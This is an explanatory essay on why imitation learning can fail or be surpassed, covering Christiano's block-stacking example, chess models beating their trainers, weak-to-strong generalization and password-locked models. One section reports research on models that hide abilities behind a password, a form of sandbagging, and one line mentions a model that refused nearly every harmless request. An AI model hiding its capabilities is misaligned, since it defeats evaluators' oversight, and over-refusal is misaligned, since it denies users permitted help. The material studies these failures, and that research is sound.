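A learner that knows what the demonstrator was trying to do can still fail by copying how it was done. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds, but the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

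By most definitions, the robot imitates the person best if it always fails. Let $f$ be the probability that it knocks the blocks over, and $1-f$ the probability that it stacks them slowly. The recordings contain fast stacks, which the robot can't produce, and failures, which it can. The only part of the behaviour-cloning loss that depends on $f$ is

$$-0.05\log f,$$

which is lowest at $f=1$. Reverse KL gives the same result. It is $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. What the person actually wants is a slow, successful stack, which appears in none of the recordings.

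Language models can fail in the same way, as when Strauss and colleagues' small model ended up refusing nearly every harmless request.

Imitation appeals to Christiano because a perfect copy never does anything the user wouldn't do. An imperfect copy may do such things, and a useful one should be able to, for example by stacking blocks slowly, which the user would never do. Christiano's fallback is to maximise either the outcome the person seems to want or a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This brings back the problems of a badly chosen reward, which imitation was meant to avoid.

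An imitator with enough data will learn everything the person does that it is capable of learning, but the robot can learn only how to fail from these recordings. Another approach is to change the demonstration. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano suggests that the person should consider what the learner can do when choosing how to do the task. Stacking the blocks slowly would solve the robot's problem, just as Zhang, Liu and colleagues solved several of their problems by rewriting their robot's teacher. Christiano adds that researchers already do this informally when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

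A learner can also imitate less of what people do. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, Christiano's later proposal copies only a small part of human behaviour, which a system can hopefully learn exactly. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation more broadly, but against arguments that it could lead to human extinction. Their conclusion doesn't solve the more ordinary problem of the robot that always fails to stack the blocks.

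### Outperforming every expert in the data

A learner can outperform the people it imitates if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of online chess games by players rated below a set limit. The training data included moves and results, but not the board or the rules. Whether the limit was 1,000 or 1,300, the models played at a level of about 1,500.

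They did so only when they chose their most probable move. Suppose $k$ experts with policies $f_1,\dots,f_k$ contribute equally to the data in every situation. The best imitation is their average $\bar f$, and its expected reward is

$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that samples its moves from this average can therefore never beat the best expert. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable move even more likely, which is like letting the experts vote. If the players blunder in different positions, the majority outvotes each blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 chose the best move 29.6% of the time with the temperature lowered, compared with 22.6% when it sampled from the average. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

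A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players is more than random mistakes. As this explanation predicts, the recorded moves of the players rated up to 1,500 were also less varied than those of the weaker group, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

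The effect can be large when errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on text by 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of a set of invented facts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the right answer can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong. If their wrong answers to a question are spread evenly over 50 alternatives, the right answer appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only 1.6% of the time.

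Real people often share misconceptions, and when they do, voting makes the model more consistently wrong. Abreu and colleagues explain that a model can still outperform every individual if people write mostly about what they know. Most text about contracts would then come from lawyers, for example, and most text about encryption from cryptographers. A model might also combine facts from both to answer a question that neither could.

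### Weak teachers and strong learners

If all the demonstrators make the same mistakes, the learner can improve on them only by using what it already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether it does. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on the true labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

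$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{learner's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with true labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the learner scores 70% after training on the teacher's labels, and the same learner scores 80% after training on true labels, the PGR is 0.5. A learner that copied the teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The learners almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest learners often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and learner were close in size. In predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

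The learners still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when they were much larger than their teachers, their accuracy started to fall before they had finished a single pass over the data. With unlimited data, they should learn to copy their teachers perfectly. Larger learners copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to learn. An extra training term that rewarded the learner for keeping its own confident predictions raised the PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest learner. The term did not help when teacher and learner were similar in size.

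Burns and colleagues warn that a language model may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a small model, because it was trained on so much human text. Their learners' pretraining data also included human-level answers to similar problems, whereas the pretraining data of a superhuman model may not include any superhuman answers.

Later work has confirmed some of these limits and challenged others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds that depend on the weak teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports recovering almost the whole gap by learning when to trust the teacher.

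In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The learner was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was one with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat answers. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted how the learner already grouped the examples, and it reached 0.75.

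In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on judging mathematics (0.94) and, less well, code (0.47). One of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the true labels, which nobody would have for a task that people can't judge.

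### Abilities hidden by imitation

A model that has learned to imitate a weaker one may still have its original ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the models' full ability without the password.

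For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives much less information than a full solution. Good solutions to one kind of mathematics problem also restored performance on other kinds. So imitating the weaker model had mostly changed when these models used their abilities, without removing the abilities themselves.

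The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models trained on solutions by Llama 7B, a mediocre demonstrator, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own best performance, however many solutions the training included. Reinforcement learning worked without any good demonstrations, but only if the answers the model gave were sometimes right. In mathematics, the imitated model was so bad that there were too few correct answers to reward.

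Roger describes an odd preliminary finding from the same project, in which 200 training steps on just two poor solutions also brought back part of the hidden ability. The method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) instead alters a model's internal activity as it writes. It recovered hidden programming ability in three specialised models but was unreliable in a general reasoning model.

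These abilities may be unusually easy to recover, because the models practised them whenever they saw the password. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. Even so, a low score from a model trained on human answers is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about a safety evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by an earlier, weaker model.

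### Using human demonstrations when the model is better

When a model is already better than the person at a task, demonstrations are more useful for showing what is wanted than for teaching how to do it. A few excellent answers may be enough to show this. Training on thousands of average answers gives the model more practice at making the mistakes they contain. If a developer has only average answers, the results of Burns and colleagues suggest stopping training early.

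People can also give better demonstrations with help. Christiano suggests in *Against mimicry* that a person could work with one AI system to produce the examples that train another. For instance, a programmer might choose the best of several solutions written by a model and correct it. This improves the demonstrations, but the person still has to recognise a good solution.

If developers need many human answers, the chess results are a reason to collect them from people who work independently. Detailed instructions that make everyone answer alike could turn individual mistakes into shared ones, which voting can't remove. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts avoids the limit set by human ability, provided the model sometimes succeeds.

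None of this is enough when people can neither produce nor recognise a good answer. Burns and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. A model might be able to tell whether the code is safe, but if it learns from people's verdicts, it may instead learn to predict what they would say.
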